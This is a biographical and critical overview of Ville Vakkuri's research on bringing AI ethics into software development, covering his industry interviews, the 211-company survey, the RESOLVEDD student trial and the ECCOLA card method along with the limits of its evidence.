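# Ville Vakkuri and his research on AI ethics in software development

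## Career, training and collaborators

Ville Vakkuri is a Finnish researcher who studies how software developers can act on ethical principles when they build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. He trained in theology and social ethics, then took a doctorate in information systems at the University of Jyväskylä in 2022 and became a postdoctoral researcher in communication studies at the University of Vaasa. With colleagues at Jyväskylä, he developed ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards that prompts AI developers to consider ethical questions as they work. His later work is on how people experience privacy and ethics in everyday technology, and how ethics tools affect the developers who use them.

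### AI ethics guidelines and agile development

In the second half of the 2010s, governments, companies and professional bodies began publishing AI ethics guidelines, which list principles such as transparency and fairness. Google, Microsoft and Intel all wrote some, and *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019), an early paper from Vakkuri's group, cites all three companies. Two of the best-known sets of guidelines came from outside industry.

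The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, produced *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems published drafts for comment in 2016 and 2017 and a first edition in 2019. The book is nearly 300 pages long and starts from eight general principles: human rights, well-being, people's control over their own data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and the competence of a system's operators. Two of Vakkuri's five dissertation articles use the phrase "ethically aligned" in their titles.

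An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group attached a trial list of questions that organisations could use to assess their own systems. Neither the guidelines nor the questions are legally binding.

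Developers seldom get their daily tasks from documents of this sort. Many teams use agile development, building software in short rounds and revising their plans after each. A round of fixed length, usually a few weeks, is called a sprint. Tasks waiting for a sprint sit in the backlog, a list that the team reorders as priorities change. Teams often write these tasks as user stories, short statements of what a user needs from the system and why. A bank's team might write, "As a loan applicant, I want to save a half-finished form so that I can complete it later." A developer can estimate the effort, build the feature, test it and cross it off within one sprint.

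Before a development team can apply a principle such as "transparency", somebody must decide what it requires of the particular product, for example whether a bank should give rejected applicants the reasons for its decision, and in how much detail. The team then has to find time for the extra work alongside features that customers are paying for. In the dissertation *Implementing AI ethics in software development*, Vakkuri (2022) wrote that guidelines "have lacked actionability" and that developers have struggled to turn them into concrete actions. In a related experiment in 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill showed students and professional developers the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, and found no measurable effect on how they decided a set of short test cases. Published AI ethics principles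 seldom change what developers do, a pattern researchers call the gap between principles and practice.

### From theology to information systems

Before he researched AI ethics, Vakkuri took a master's degree in theology at the University of Helsinki, according to *AI Ethics Panel Discussion*, a University of Vaasa notice for an event in May 2022. He majored in social ethics, which concerns moral questions about institutions and society. According to the same notice, he had spent the past five years at Jyväskylä, so he must have started there in about 2017.

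As a doctoral student, Vakkuri had partly philosophical interests. His staff page on the CVDI Wiki, *Ville Vakkuri*, last edited in May 2021, lists "philosophical conceptualization" and machine ethics alongside the practical implementation of ethics. Machine ethics usually means trying to build moral reasoning into machines. Vakkuri's dissertation is about the people who build the machines and their work routines, so it belongs more to information systems and software engineering than to philosophy.

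Vakkuri defended his dissertation in the spring of 2022, according to the University of Vaasa's *Our Team* page. The date was most likely 27 May, which appears in the web address of Jyväskylä's announcement, to which the University of Vaasa links. This fits with the dissertation being added to Jyväskylä's publication archive on 18 May, and with the organisers of the Vaasa panel mentioning only his theology degree when they introduced him as a panellist on 25 May.

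The panel was about loneliness in the age of AI. Jaana Hallamaa, professor of social ethics at Helsinki, also spoke. The organisers wanted to challenge the field's focus on design and development. They asked whether practical, step-by-step approaches, like the one Vakkuri had just argued for in his dissertation, are suited to making ethical AI systems at all.

### The dissertation

The question that joins the five articles is how to influence developers so that they identify ethical issues, and consider them, at the various stages of development. Vakkuri looked for the answer in the tools that developers use at work, and in ways of turning philosophical ideas and principles into development practices. The articles are these:

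1. "The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), with Pekka Abrahamsson: a survey of the field's vocabulary, which turned up 37 recurring keywords in 83 academic papers.
2. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2022), with Kai-Kristian Kemell, Joni Kultanen, Mikko Siponen and Abrahamsson: an empirical study of the view from industry.
3. *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), with Kemell, Kultanen and Abrahamsson: survey data from 211 software companies.
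4. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2019), with Kemell: a trial, on five student projects, of RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step decision procedure from business ethics.
5. *ECCOLA* (2021), with Kemell, Marianna Jantunen, Erika Halme and Abrahamsson: the card method, which the team developed over several years.

The dissertation's articles are numbered by their place in the argument rather than by date. Vakkuri starts with concepts, moves on to what companies do, tries out an existing tool and then offers a new one. The second article was in circulation by 2019, when Vakkuri and Kemell cited it in their RESOLVEDD paper, but it didn't appear in a journal until 2022, and the dissertation's record still lists it as forthcoming. Vakkuri describes all five articles as qualitative, which suits the set as a whole but is an odd label for the third, with its 211 companies.

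Vakkuri writes that ECCOLA "helps to raise awareness of ethical issues" and gives developers a process for bringing ethical considerations into their work. He does not claim in the abstract that systems built with the cards are fairer or safer, and a team could become more aware of a problem without changing the product.

### Colleagues at Jyväskylä

Abrahamsson, a professor of software engineering with long experience of agile methods, co-wrote four of the five articles. In 2004, at VTT, Finland's state-owned research centre, he and colleagues published Mobile-D, an agile method with which a team of fewer than ten people could deliver a mobile phone application in under ten weeks. A former student of theology was unlikely to know which instructions developers will follow or how much paperwork they will put up with. Abrahamsson had also studied developers themselves. In their RESOLVEDD paper,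 Vakkuri and Kemell cite his work on commitment in software process improvement and a study he wrote with Daniel Graziotin and Xiaofeng Wang on whether happy developers are more productive. He has since left Jyväskylä, and in July 2026 *People*, a Tampere University project page, listed him as professor of software engineering at Tampere.

Kemell also co-wrote four of the articles and was Vakkuri's only co-author on the RESOLVEDD trial. They continued to work together after the doctorate. In *Utilizing User Stories to Bring AI Ethics into Practice in Software Engineering*, Kemell, Vakkuri and Halme (2022) proposed writing ethical requirements as user stories, a format agile teams already know.

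Jantunen and Halme joined the ECCOLA work after Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020) had published a first account of the method in a conference paper, *ECCOLA*. Both co-wrote the longer journal article that followed a year later. For a master's thesis, *Practical implications of ethics in AI development*, Jantunen (2020) studied how developers of AI prototypes saw ethics and what they did about it, and separately reviewed the guidelines that corporations, institutions and governments publish. Jantunen went on to a doctorate on fitting AI ethics into software engineering processes, and the University of Jyväskylä's *Dissertation* (2025) announced the defence for 28 March 2025. Halme's clearest contribution is to the research on requirements, as a co-author of the user-story paper.

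*Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (Vakkuri, Jantunen and colleagues, 2021) calls for a maturity model, a staged scale on which an organisation can rate how well it carries out a process. Vakkuri and four of his co-authors worked in Jyväskylä's Faculty of Information Technology at the time. The other two were Anh Nguyen-Duc in Norway and Tommi Mikkonen in Helsinki.

### Vaasa and Copenhagen

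Vakkuri joined BUGGED, a project led by Rebekah Rousi, as a postdoctoral researcher. On 30 May 2022, the University of Vaasa reported that the Academy of Finland, now called the Research Council of Finland, had awarded Rousi funding. The project had 500,000 euros of external funding and was due to run from September 2022 to August 2026. It concerns pervasive systems, which are computers spread through ordinary surroundings and devices. The University of Vaasa's *Emotional Experience of Privacy and Ethics in Everyday Pervasive Systems (BUGGED)* argues that cyber security designers neglect everyday internet users, and that hardly anyone has examined how it feels to live with these systems and their weaknesses.

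This was a change of subject for Vakkuri, from developers' working routines to users' feelings. Rousi's background explains much of the change. She has a doctorate in cognitive science, specialises in user experience, and writes on emotions and trust as well as ethics. She has also practised as a performance artist and printmaker since 2003. The University of Vaasa later appointed her Professor of Communication and Digital Economy.

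On 23 November 2022 the Nokia Foundation gave Vakkuri a Jorma Ollila Grant of 24,000 euros, which let him continue his older line of work during a year of research and teaching at the University of Copenhagen. His host was Irina Shklovski, a professor in the Human-Centered Computing section of the computer science department. The project, "Simple Tools for Complex Issues, Approaching AI Ethics Issues through Education", aimed to reach students before they had formed professional habits, as his laboratory explained in the University of Vaasa's *Ethical AI one card at a time*. ECCOLA had by then gone through seven versions.

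The Copenhagen connection also led to research that scrutinizes tools like ECCOLA. Sonja Rattay, then a doctoral researcher there, was writing a thesis on ethics in practice for designing AI, titled "You are doing it wrong" (University of Copenhagen, *PhD defence by Sonja Rattay*). In 2024 Rattay, Vakkuri, Marco Rozendaal and Shklovski published a paper on moral stress, the anxiety that comes from doubting whether one can meet one's moral obligations. They used ethnography, close observation of people at work over a long period, to study practitioners who were adopting an ethics tool. TU Delft's repository page *Ville Vakkuri* lists a second paper from the same line of research.

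Vakkuri's most recent project is MisLead, a study of how online shops deceive consumers, particularly in fast fashion. According to Research.fi's *Misleading consumers*, the Research Council of Finland decided on 17 June 2025 to fund it with 589,966 euros, and it runs until 2029. Its planned products include a tool for spotting dark patterns, which are user interface features that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. Shklovski sits on its scientific advisory board. Vakkuri was one of four work package leaders when the University of Vaasa announced the award in June 2025 in *Deceptive practices and online manipulation under scrutiny*.

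His present role is less certain. On 4 May 2026, the University of Vaasa's *Misleading Consumers* introduced the MisLead researchers individually but did not include him. Three of the original leaders were still in place, and Rousi was in charge of the package on deceptive design. The university gave no reason for his omission. Its *Expertise* page still listed him in both BUGGED and MisLead on 22 August 2026, and his Finnish-language staff profile still listed him as a postdoctoral researcher on 31 July. Neither page is strong evidence of his role that summer. The *Expertise* entry dates from after MisLead won its funding in June 2025, but perhaps not long after, and the staff profile uses the funder's old name. BUGGED was due to end in August 2026, and Vakkuri's position since then is unconfirmed.

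## What companies did about AI ethics

Vakkuri argued for studying AI ethics in practice because its problems were no longer hypothetical. In *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Vakkuri and Abrahamsson (2018) wrote that ethicists had discussed AI since the field began, but had focused mostly on theory and possible future effects. Cheap computing power and new ways of handling large amounts of data had since made AI useful for real problems. They dated this change to 2012, when Google ran a deep learning experiment on 16,000 processor cores and significantly improved the best results on a standard image classification test. In their 2020 survey article, Vakkuri and colleagues pointed to harm that had already happened. Amazon had built a recruitment tool that learned from past hires to prefer men, and Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data for political advertising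 without their consent.

### Mapping the vocabulary

Researchers who wrote about these problems had not agreed on terms for them, or even on a name for the field. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson therefore began by counting the keywords that researchers had chosen for their own papers. On 11 March 2018 they searched five academic databases for work on both AI and ethics and retrieved 1,062 papers, 617 of them from ProQuest. They kept scholarly journal articles in English, published in 2012 or later, that had full text and author-chosen keywords available and dealt with ethics and AI or a related technology.

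The 83 papers that passed had 324 different keywords between them. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson excluded "artificial intelligence" and "ethics", because their search terms guaranteed that both would appear, and kept the 37 others that appeared in at least two papers. "Machine ethics" was the most common, appearing in 16 papers, followed by "robotics" in 11 and "robots" in seven. They sorted the 37 keywords into nine categories, including robotics, law and regulation, and autonomous vehicles. One category, "AGI and AI risk", contained "artificial general intelligence" (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), "superintelligence" and "existential risk", each of which appeared in only two or three papers.

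Fairness, bias and transparency were all missing from the list, and so was machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Vakkuri and Abrahamsson suspected that people were discussing the ethics of machine learning under other headings. They were probably right, but this is also a weakness of the method, because the sample could easily miss a paper on biased algorithms that didn't list "ethics" as a keyword. Counting keywords also splits single topics, so "self-driving cars", "driverless cars" and "autonomous vehicle" each got an entry.

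Five years later a larger team, with Vakkuri as fourth author, extended the mapping in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Research Field of AI Ethics* (Vainio-Pekka, Agbese and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to know how much of the field dealt with explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand. They searched the same five databases for papers from 2012 to 2021, using a much wider set of words in titles and abstracts. Screening and removing duplicates left 4,411 papers. Of these, 2,192 were about AI ethics and met the other conditions, but only 503 used empirical data. The rest were theory, opinion, proposals and literature reviews.

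Vainio-Pekka and colleagues kept the 142 of the 503 empirical papers that dealt with explainability. Most of these proposed a new solution, often a computational one, and 65 were mainly about bias, partly because the team had decided to count bias as a related topic. Fourteen looked at what practitioners expected or thought. Only four examined how industry was putting AI ethics into practice, and at least one of those came from Vakkuri's own group. Because the team had excluded the other 361 papers, four isn't a count of all the research on industry, but it suggests that little was known about companies when the Jyväskylä group began asking them about AI ethics.

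### From principles to interview questions

The group built the framework for the company studies before the first mapping, in late 2017 according to *AI Ethics in Industry*. It took the framework's three principles from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. Two of them, transparency and accountability, do not appear among the 37 keywords. The group drew on the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* for concrete things a developer might do about each principle.

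| Principle | Meaning in the framework | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can understand the system and how its developers made it | Traceable features, predictable behaviour, clear decision-making, a record of which developer decided what |
| Accountability | Developers can explain and justify their decisions to the people concerned, and have considered legal and social liability | Preparation for surprises and misuse, error handling, data security |
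| Responsibility | Developers feel a moral obligation to act ethically | Their sense of responsibility, whom they hold responsible for harm, how they deal with problems, their worries about the software, their attitude to sensitive data |

Transparency supports the other two principles, because nobody can tell who is answerable for a malfunction without knowing how the system works and who designed it that way. Dignum describes responsibility as a chain that links a system's actions to all the decisions people made about it. The researchers found that definition impossible to act on and treated responsibility as an attitude instead. A developer could approach it by asking, "would I be fine with using my own system?"

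Vakkuri and his colleagues left fairness out of the framework. It was only an emerging topic in 2017, and by 2019 they acknowledged that the framework needed it. Little can therefore be learned from their early interviews about whether companies worried about discrimination.

In the interviews, the researchers mostly avoided the word "ethics" because people understand it so differently. To assess transparency, for example, they asked how well a team documented its work and whether it could trace a decision back to the person who made it. They then sorted the answers using a model from Abrahamsson's earlier research on commitment, listing each person's concerns and any action taken on them. Vakkuri and colleagues compare this to losing weight, where somebody who worries about their weight but changes neither diet nor exercise isn't committed to losing it.

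### What developers said and did

In the first interview study, Vakkuri and colleagues spoke to six people at five companies, which ranged from firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All were Finnish companies or the Finnish branches of international ones. All six respondents agreed that considering ethics was useful to the organisation, but said that their AI development practices did not take ethics into account.

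Despite that "no", the companies had done a fair amount of relevant work. Four of the five had taken steps to track who decided what, mainly through documentation. One team, which made medical software, had removed functions to make its system more predictable. All six respondents worried about unpredictable behaviour and had some idea of what they would do after an incident, although in some cases the plan was little more than to react and apologise. The companies did these things because customers or regulators required them, or because they were necessary for good engineering.

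Respondents paid less attention to people outside the development team. They thought users had little need to know how a system worked, and one gave the example of workers on a paper mill floor. They also expected those users to judge the system's suggestions critically and to bear the main responsibility for acting on them. Vakkuri and colleagues noted that these positions are hard to reconcile, since people who don't know how a system works can't easily check it. Respondents also thought of harm mainly as physical injury and overlooked social and emotional effects.

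The researchers concluded that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and raises their awareness of those issues. Their evidence for raised awareness is the weaker of the two. The development lead at the medical company told them that strict rules led the team to think about ethics "even less", because the rules had already settled so much.

The next study, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), drew on interviews with eight people on three Finnish healthcare projects, each at a different company. One team was building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, another a diagnostic tool based on speech recognition, and the third an indoor navigation system. In a longer account of the same projects, published in 2020, the researchers said they had expected to find more ethical consideration in healthcare than elsewhere because of medicine's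 ethical traditions and Finland's strict rules on patient data.

The team behind the diagnostic tool had never discussed how it might affect the people who took its test, although they could take it unsupervised and it could influence whether they were diagnosed with a memory illness. The developers thought it enough to stress that the system did not make the formal diagnosis. A data analyst on the marginalisation project could imagine its tool misdirecting regional funds or prompting a school to do something useless, but added that "no one is going to die because of it".

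The marginalisation team understood its own algorithms in depth, and transparency was a formal requirement of its project. The other two teams relied on third-party components without fully understanding them, and were not much concerned by this. All three took data security seriously and could describe how they prevented errors in their code. None had a plan for what to do if its system behaved unexpectedly in use. In the 2020 account, several developers excused such gaps by saying they were only making a prototype. The researchers argued that prototypes shape the products that follow, and that some early design decisions are hard to reverse.

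At least five of the eight interviewees were junior staff, who may not have known what their managers, lawyers or customers had considered. Their answers are good evidence of their own work but weaker evidence of what their companies did. The developers were not indifferent to harm. Vakkuri and colleagues report that the interviewees could, when asked, think of ways their systems might hurt people, but had no method for analysing the problem or acting on it. The interview itself may have prompted some of this concern, since the developers seemed to recognise the risks only once somebody had raised them.

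### The survey of 211 companies

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Vakkuri and colleagues surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies. Of the companies, 111 were Finnish, 53 were American and the rest were from 18 other countries. The researchers gathered most responses in structured face-to-face interviews and the others online, buying the American ones through a SurveyMonkey panel. Respondents rated statements on a scale and answered some open questions. About two-thirds rated their personal influence over what their company's software did in the upper part of the scale.

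| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Skipped the question or didn't know | 39% |
| Personal responsibility for harm caused by the software | Felt responsible | 49% of those who answered |
| The company's responsibility | Meeting mandatory standards is enough | 36% of those who answered |
| Documentation | Meeting mandatory standards is enough | 43% of those who answered |
| Documentation | Scarce or non-existent | 26% |
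| Tracing decisions to individuals | Can do so | 43% |
| Fallback plan for irregular behaviour | Has one | 48% |
| Misuse of the system | Not possible | 51% |
| Problems caused by unexpected operation | Has had them | 34% |

The researchers set out to measure how much better AI companies understood AI ethics than other software companies did. They found no notable difference between the 106 companies that developed AI and the rest, so they pooled the answers. They inferred that companies treated AI as just another feature when it came to ethics. That is plausible, but much of the questionnaire was about documentation, liability and fallback plans, which matter to any software company. AI companies could have answered such questions like the others without overlooking what was special about their products. The article also gives no separate figures for the two groups, so readers can't judge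 how similar their answers were.

Vakkuri and colleagues also wrote that AI ethics guidelines appeared to have had no notable effect on practice. A single survey cannot show this, because it has no earlier measurement for comparison. The article came out in spring 2020, about a year after the European guidelines, so companies had had little time to change their routines.

The answers were also self-reported, which probably made companies look better than they were. Many of the companies that claimed to trace decisions to individuals gave open answers that made the researchers doubt the claim. Although 51% believed that nobody could misuse their system, their confidence is a poor guide to its safety. The 39% without an answer on liability are harder to interpret, because some may never have thought about it, while others may have worked at companies where a legal department handled it.

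At the end of the article, Vakkuri and colleagues warned companies against handing ethics to a high-level committee or a single person, and against leaving developers without a method. They advised involving the entire development team and adding ethical requirements to the backlog as user stories.

### Measuring companies against the European requirements

The European Commission's guidelines include fairness, which the early framework left out. In *How Do Software Companies Deal with Artificial Intelligence Ethics?*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2022) compared the practices of 39 companies working with AI against the seven requirements in those guidelines. They found a notable gap between the practices and the requirements. In particular, the companies did not address the requirements for societal and environmental well-being or for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

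Vakkuri and colleagues describe these requirements as new to software development, which may explain the neglect. The interviews had shown that software teams already had routines for security and documentation before AI ethics guidelines existed. They had no comparable routine for checking whether a product would treat women and men alike. A company could keep its data safe and its code well documented while selling a loan-scoring system that disadvantaged a minority. The 39 companies may not have fully met the other five requirements either, but they neglected these two more.

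### Developers' concerns in 2025

All these company studies describe practice before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the percentages may not reflect what companies do now. The change in the law matters especially for companies like those that said in the survey that meeting mandatory standards was enough, because a stricter legal minimum obliges them to do more even if their attitude stays the same.

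In doctoral research that the University of Jyväskylä reported on in March 2025, Jantunen asked AI developers and researchers what worried them about different AI scenarios. They named risks to privacy and self-determination, and the possibility that AI would absorb bias against groups such as women. These worries are much broader than the physical injuries that developers had in mind in 2019, but they are weak evidence that developers had changed. Jantunen's respondents were reacting to scenarios, while the earlier interviewees were describing their own products. Jantunen's group also included researchers, whom Jantunen found to have an especially deep understanding of ethics.

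The old and new findings agree on the lack of practical methods. Jantunen concluded that developers and researchers still needed effective ways to bring ethics into everyday software work, and called for a clearer division of responsibility among the developers on AI projects.

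## The ECCOLA method and the evidence for it

In early 2018, Vakkuri and colleagues searched for a practical method made for AI ethics and found none. They turned to RESOLVEDD, the business ethics procedure that Raymond Pfeiffer and Ralph Forsberg had devised to teach practical ethics to undergraduates.

### The RESOLVEDD trial

The name RESOLVEDD stands for nine steps. The user reviews the facts of a case, identifies the ethical conflict, and lists possible solutions. For each solution, the user works out the outcomes, the likely impact on people's lives, and the values it would uphold or violate. The user then evaluates the options, makes a decision, and defends it. RESOLVEDD has no moral theory, so users apply whatever values they hold. It also gives them no feedback on whether they have chosen well.

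Five teams of four or five undergraduates at Jyväskylä designed a futuristic product and made a prototype during a ten-week course that made using RESOLVEDD a design requirement. Each team also had to present a poster showing the ethical issues it had found and how it justified its solutions. Vakkuri and Kemell interviewed the teams after the course and reported in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* that the procedure had led the students to keep a better written record of their decisions and reasons, and to think more about their own responsibility. One team worried that somebody might misuse its vehicle, so it added biometric registration to keep other people from using it.

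The records covered the design process but contained little about how the finished systems would work, which is unsurprising for student concepts. RESOLVEDD didn't help the teams work out who would be accountable for harm. Some teams left that to the end user, and some said their product was only a prototype, as the healthcare developers had.

The students disliked the procedure. A member of one team said, "RESOLVEDD didn't give us any answers to anything!" Another team got much more out of discussing ethical issues among themselves, then picked an angle from the discussion to fill in the required paperwork. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from these conversations.

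In *Ethically Aligned Design*, which shares its title with the IEEE guidelines, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) explain why the students' commitment didn't last. They distinguish affective commitment, which comes from believing in the work, from normative commitment, which comes from feeling obliged to do it. The students had only normative commitment. They cared about making a feasible product, finishing on time and competing with the other teams, and they didn't think RESOLVEDD helped with any of these. Once the course no longer required it, they had no reason to continue. The researchers didn't follow the students into later projects, so they have evidence only that nobody wanted to keep using RESOLVEDD, not that everybody stopped.

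They also concluded that the "mere presence" of an ethical tool makes developers more responsible, even when they use it unwillingly. The trial can't establish this, because every team used RESOLVEDD. The lectures, the regular sessions with teachers or the prospect of presenting a poster on ethics might have had the same effect. Vakkuri and Kemell left open whether another method would have worked as well.

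### How ECCOLA works

The group began developing ECCOLA in the second half of 2018. They kept RESOLVEDD's practice of writing decisions down and drew the content mainly from the IEEE guidelines, later adding material from the European ones. The version published in 2021 sorts the cards into eight themes. The list below follows *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (Agbese, Alanen and colleagues, 2021). The overview in the journal article on ECCOLA puts cards 7 to 9 under safety and security instead. This is probably a mistake, since the same article describes privacy and data quality as parts of the data theme.

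| Theme | Cards |
|---|---|
| Analyze | 0 Stakeholder analysis |
| Transparency | 1 Types of transparency; 2 Explainability; 3 Communication; 4 Documenting trade-offs; 5 Traceability; 6 System reliability |
| Data | 7 Privacy and data; 8 Data quality; 9 Access to data |
| Agency and oversight | 10 Human agency; 11 Human oversight |
| Safety and security | 12 System security; 13 System safety |
| Fairness | 14 Accessibility; 15 Stakeholder participation |
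| Wellbeing | 16 Environmental impact; 17 Social impact |
| Accountability | 18 Auditability; 19 Ability to redress; 20 Minimising negative impacts |

No card has bias or discrimination in its title, although companies had neglected fairness more than most other requirements. A team could still discuss biased training data under card 8, which has questions about what counts as good or poor data in the system.

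Half of each card contains a motivation, which explains why the issue matters; a list of things to do, mostly questions; and a practical example. The other half is blank for notes. In the 2020 conference paper, Vakkuri and colleagues reproduce card 3, on communication. Its motivation is that open communication can earn trust. Its questions include whether users know they are dealing with an AI system, and what the team does with their feedback. The practical example contrasts a product that clearly states what data it collects, and why, with a phone application that simply demands access to the camera and storage.

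ECCOLA gives no answers to these questions, because its developers think that correct answers are rare in ethics. It is also meant to work alongside whatever development method a company already has. In each sprint, the team repeats three steps:

1. **Prepare.** Choose the cards that are relevant to the sprint, and record why some are in and others are out.
2. **Review.** Keep the chosen cards at hand during the work, and write down the actions taken and any ethical discussions.
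3. **Evaluate.** Check that the team did what it planned, then revise the selection for the next sprint.

Everyone involved should read the whole deck before the first cards are selected. ECCOLA's developers suggest sorting the deck into one pile for early planning, another for use throughout the project and, if necessary, a third for evaluating decisions near the end.

### One sprint with card 7

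During the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers ran introductory workshops in which groups designed a mobile app to track the disease and limit its spread. The groups worked through three short sprints, each with new features or requirements. Card 7, on privacy and data, is an obvious choice for such an app. The team's decisions below are a hypothetical example.

Suppose the first requirement is to warn people who have been near an infected person. While preparing, the team chooses card 7 and the communication card. It sets aside the card on environmental impact and writes down that the application will run on phones people already own.

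During the review step, a developer proposes storing everyone's location on a central server. Card 7 is on the table, so somebody asks whether the application needs to record where people met or only that they met. The team decides to save contacts without locations, keep them on each phone and delete them after 14 days. It writes this on the card and adds the deletion feature to the backlog.

At the evaluation, the team finds that the phone deletes old contacts but an automatic backup keeps copies. The team therefore keeps card 7 in the selection and plans to fix the backup in the next sprint. If the customer then asks for a map of outbreaks, the team has to reconsider its decision about locations and probably needs card 9, on who can access the data.

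The cards made the team discuss privacy before building the feature, and a newcomer can later find out why the application stores no locations. But the team could also have chosen the central server and still followed the method, as long as it wrote down its reasons.

### How the deck changed

The group developed ECCOLA through action research, in which researchers repeatedly introduce a change, observe its effects and revise it. In early 2019 they gave the first version to 27 student teams who were devising ideas for autonomous shipping. After a week, the group collected the cards, read the notes on them and made changes. They repeated this with a second version and then a third.

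The first version used Essence, a notation for describing software development methods using standard building blocks. One type of block is an "alpha", something a team works on and whose progress it tracks. The researchers had turned transparency, accountability and responsibility into alphas. Students had to learn this notation as well as the method, and found it confusing, even though their course had assigned a book on Essence beforehand. They also found the cards too academic and hard to apply. The researchers cut jargon and the lists of academic references, and added practical examples. When the teams still couldn't see how the cards fitted together, the researchers numbered the cards and added an instruction sheet.

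On average, 53% of teams used each of the cards describing AI ethics principles, compared with 75% for each of the other cards. Teams often used the cards on practical matters such as data handling and those about the project as a whole, while the cards on accountability were among the least used. The researchers judged use by the notes, so they would have missed a card that a team discussed without writing anything on it. Even so, the gap is a problem for a method meant to introduce developers to unfamiliar ethical questions. The 2021 article has no comparable figures for later versions, so it is unclear whether better wording closed the gap.

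After the course, the researchers dropped the Essence notation and grouped the material by ethical theme. They also stopped asking users to follow a fixed process each time. A spin-off deck for blockchain ethics followed in mid-2019. Two members of a commercial project team tried it with Scrum, a common form of agile development, using about six cards per iteration. Their experience led the researchers to add the space for notes, explain more fully why each issue matters, and write new cards on stakeholders.

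Eight researchers tested the next version in two groups at a conference in late 2019. One group designed a drone for farmers, and the other designed a system to filter immigration applications. Three companies adopted ECCOLA in 2020: a maritime logistics firm with fewer than 30 employees, a data firm with fewer than ten and a multinational consultancy with more than 250. Only 11 people used the cards across all three. Early feedback from the companies led to clearer wording and numbered items in the seventh version.

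### Evidence of an effect

Vakkuri and colleagues write that ECCOLA has two "confirmable" effects, making users aware of ethical issues and leaving a record of how they made their decisions. The record is easy to confirm because the researchers collected the cards and could read what people had written. It is harder to show that awareness rose because the researchers didn't ask users beforehand what they knew or thought, so as not to steer their thinking. The 2020 paper also reports that student teams changed their product ideas after analysing the ethics, which is the closest the studies come to showing an effect on a product.

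The companies said they had fitted ECCOLA into their existing ways of working without trouble. When the 2021 article came out, however, the researchers had not yet formally interviewed them or collected their cards. The evidence consisted of notes from meetings between the researchers, who had invented the method, and people who had agreed to try it.

None of the tests had a control group, so nobody can know what the same teams would have done without the cards. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show that ECCOLA increases ethical consideration compared with using no tool, but in the next paragraph they write that one can already argue that it does.

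For the second statement they rely on indirect evidence. Their company studies suggested that developers without a tool largely ignore ethics, so almost any discussion would be an improvement. They also say that the RESOLVEDD trial found more ethical consideration when a tool was present, and that ECCOLA borrows from older approaches with a similar reputation. This evidence makes an effect likely, which is also the word they use. But the RESOLVEDD trial had no control group either, and students on a course differ from developers at unrelated companies in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the tool.

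A better trial would randomly assign similar teams to use ECCOLA, to use nothing, or to spend as long discussing ethics without the cards. The last group matters because the RESOLVEDD students preferred ordinary conversation to the procedure. Judges who didn't know which group each team was in could then compare the problems the teams found and the changes they made. Vakkuri and colleagues suggest studying whether ECCOLA helps organisations meet one set of guidelines, such as the European ones. They know of no benchmark for testing whether ECCOLA produces ethical systems.

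### Letting teams choose their cards

The student teams chose their own cards even though they were told to follow the whole process. They found the process too rigid, and it felt like one more task on top of their other work. The researchers decided to let teams choose their cards. They argue that projects differ, that not every card is relevant to every sprint, and that a light, modular method is easier to combine with agile development.

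Developers who have never thought about an issue can't easily judge whether it is relevant. A team that thinks of harm only as physical injury may well discard the card on social impact. Teams made little use of the cards on ethical principles, which suggests that they tend to skip unfamiliar material, although some of those cards may have been irrelevant to their projects. Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether users make informed decisions about what to leave out, or whether going through every card would make them consider ethics more.

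Reading the full deck first and recording the reason for excluding each card should both help. But a team can record a bad reason, and the method doesn't require anyone outside the team to check it. Letting teams choose their cards is still a sensible compromise, because a complete process doesn't help if developers ignore it. A company could reduce the risk by making a few cards compulsory, such as those on stakeholders and privacy.

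### The deployment model and the governance gaps

In *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021), Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues propose that compliance staff, risk managers and others with an interest in the product join the developers in choosing cards. Each person gets 21 tokens to distribute among the 21 cards, and may give a card none. The cards with the most tokens get the highest priority.

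The model also gives each card a disagreement score, which is the number of people whose allocations differ from the median by more than one token. For example, suppose five people give a card 4, 4, 5, 4 and 1 tokens. The card has 18 tokens in total and a median of 4. Only the person who gave it 1 token is more than one away from the median, so the disagreement score is 1. After some development work, everyone rates how well the team has covered each card on a scale from 1 to 5. A chart shows average ratings of 4 or more in green, ratings from 3 to just under 4 in yellow, and ratings below 3 in red.

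This could expose a disagreement that a team of developers would not have noticed. It could also hide a serious issue that affects only people who aren't taking part. The ratings are opinions, often from the people who built the product, so a green chart would show that they were satisfied with their work. Antikainen and colleagues presented the model as a concept and had not tested it.

They are less cautious about ECCOLA itself, writing that it has "proven results" in increasing ethical consideration. They support this partly with a quotation from the RESOLVEDD study about the effect of an ethical tool's presence. They also cite that study for an effect when use of the tool is not enforced, although the students in it had to use the tool.

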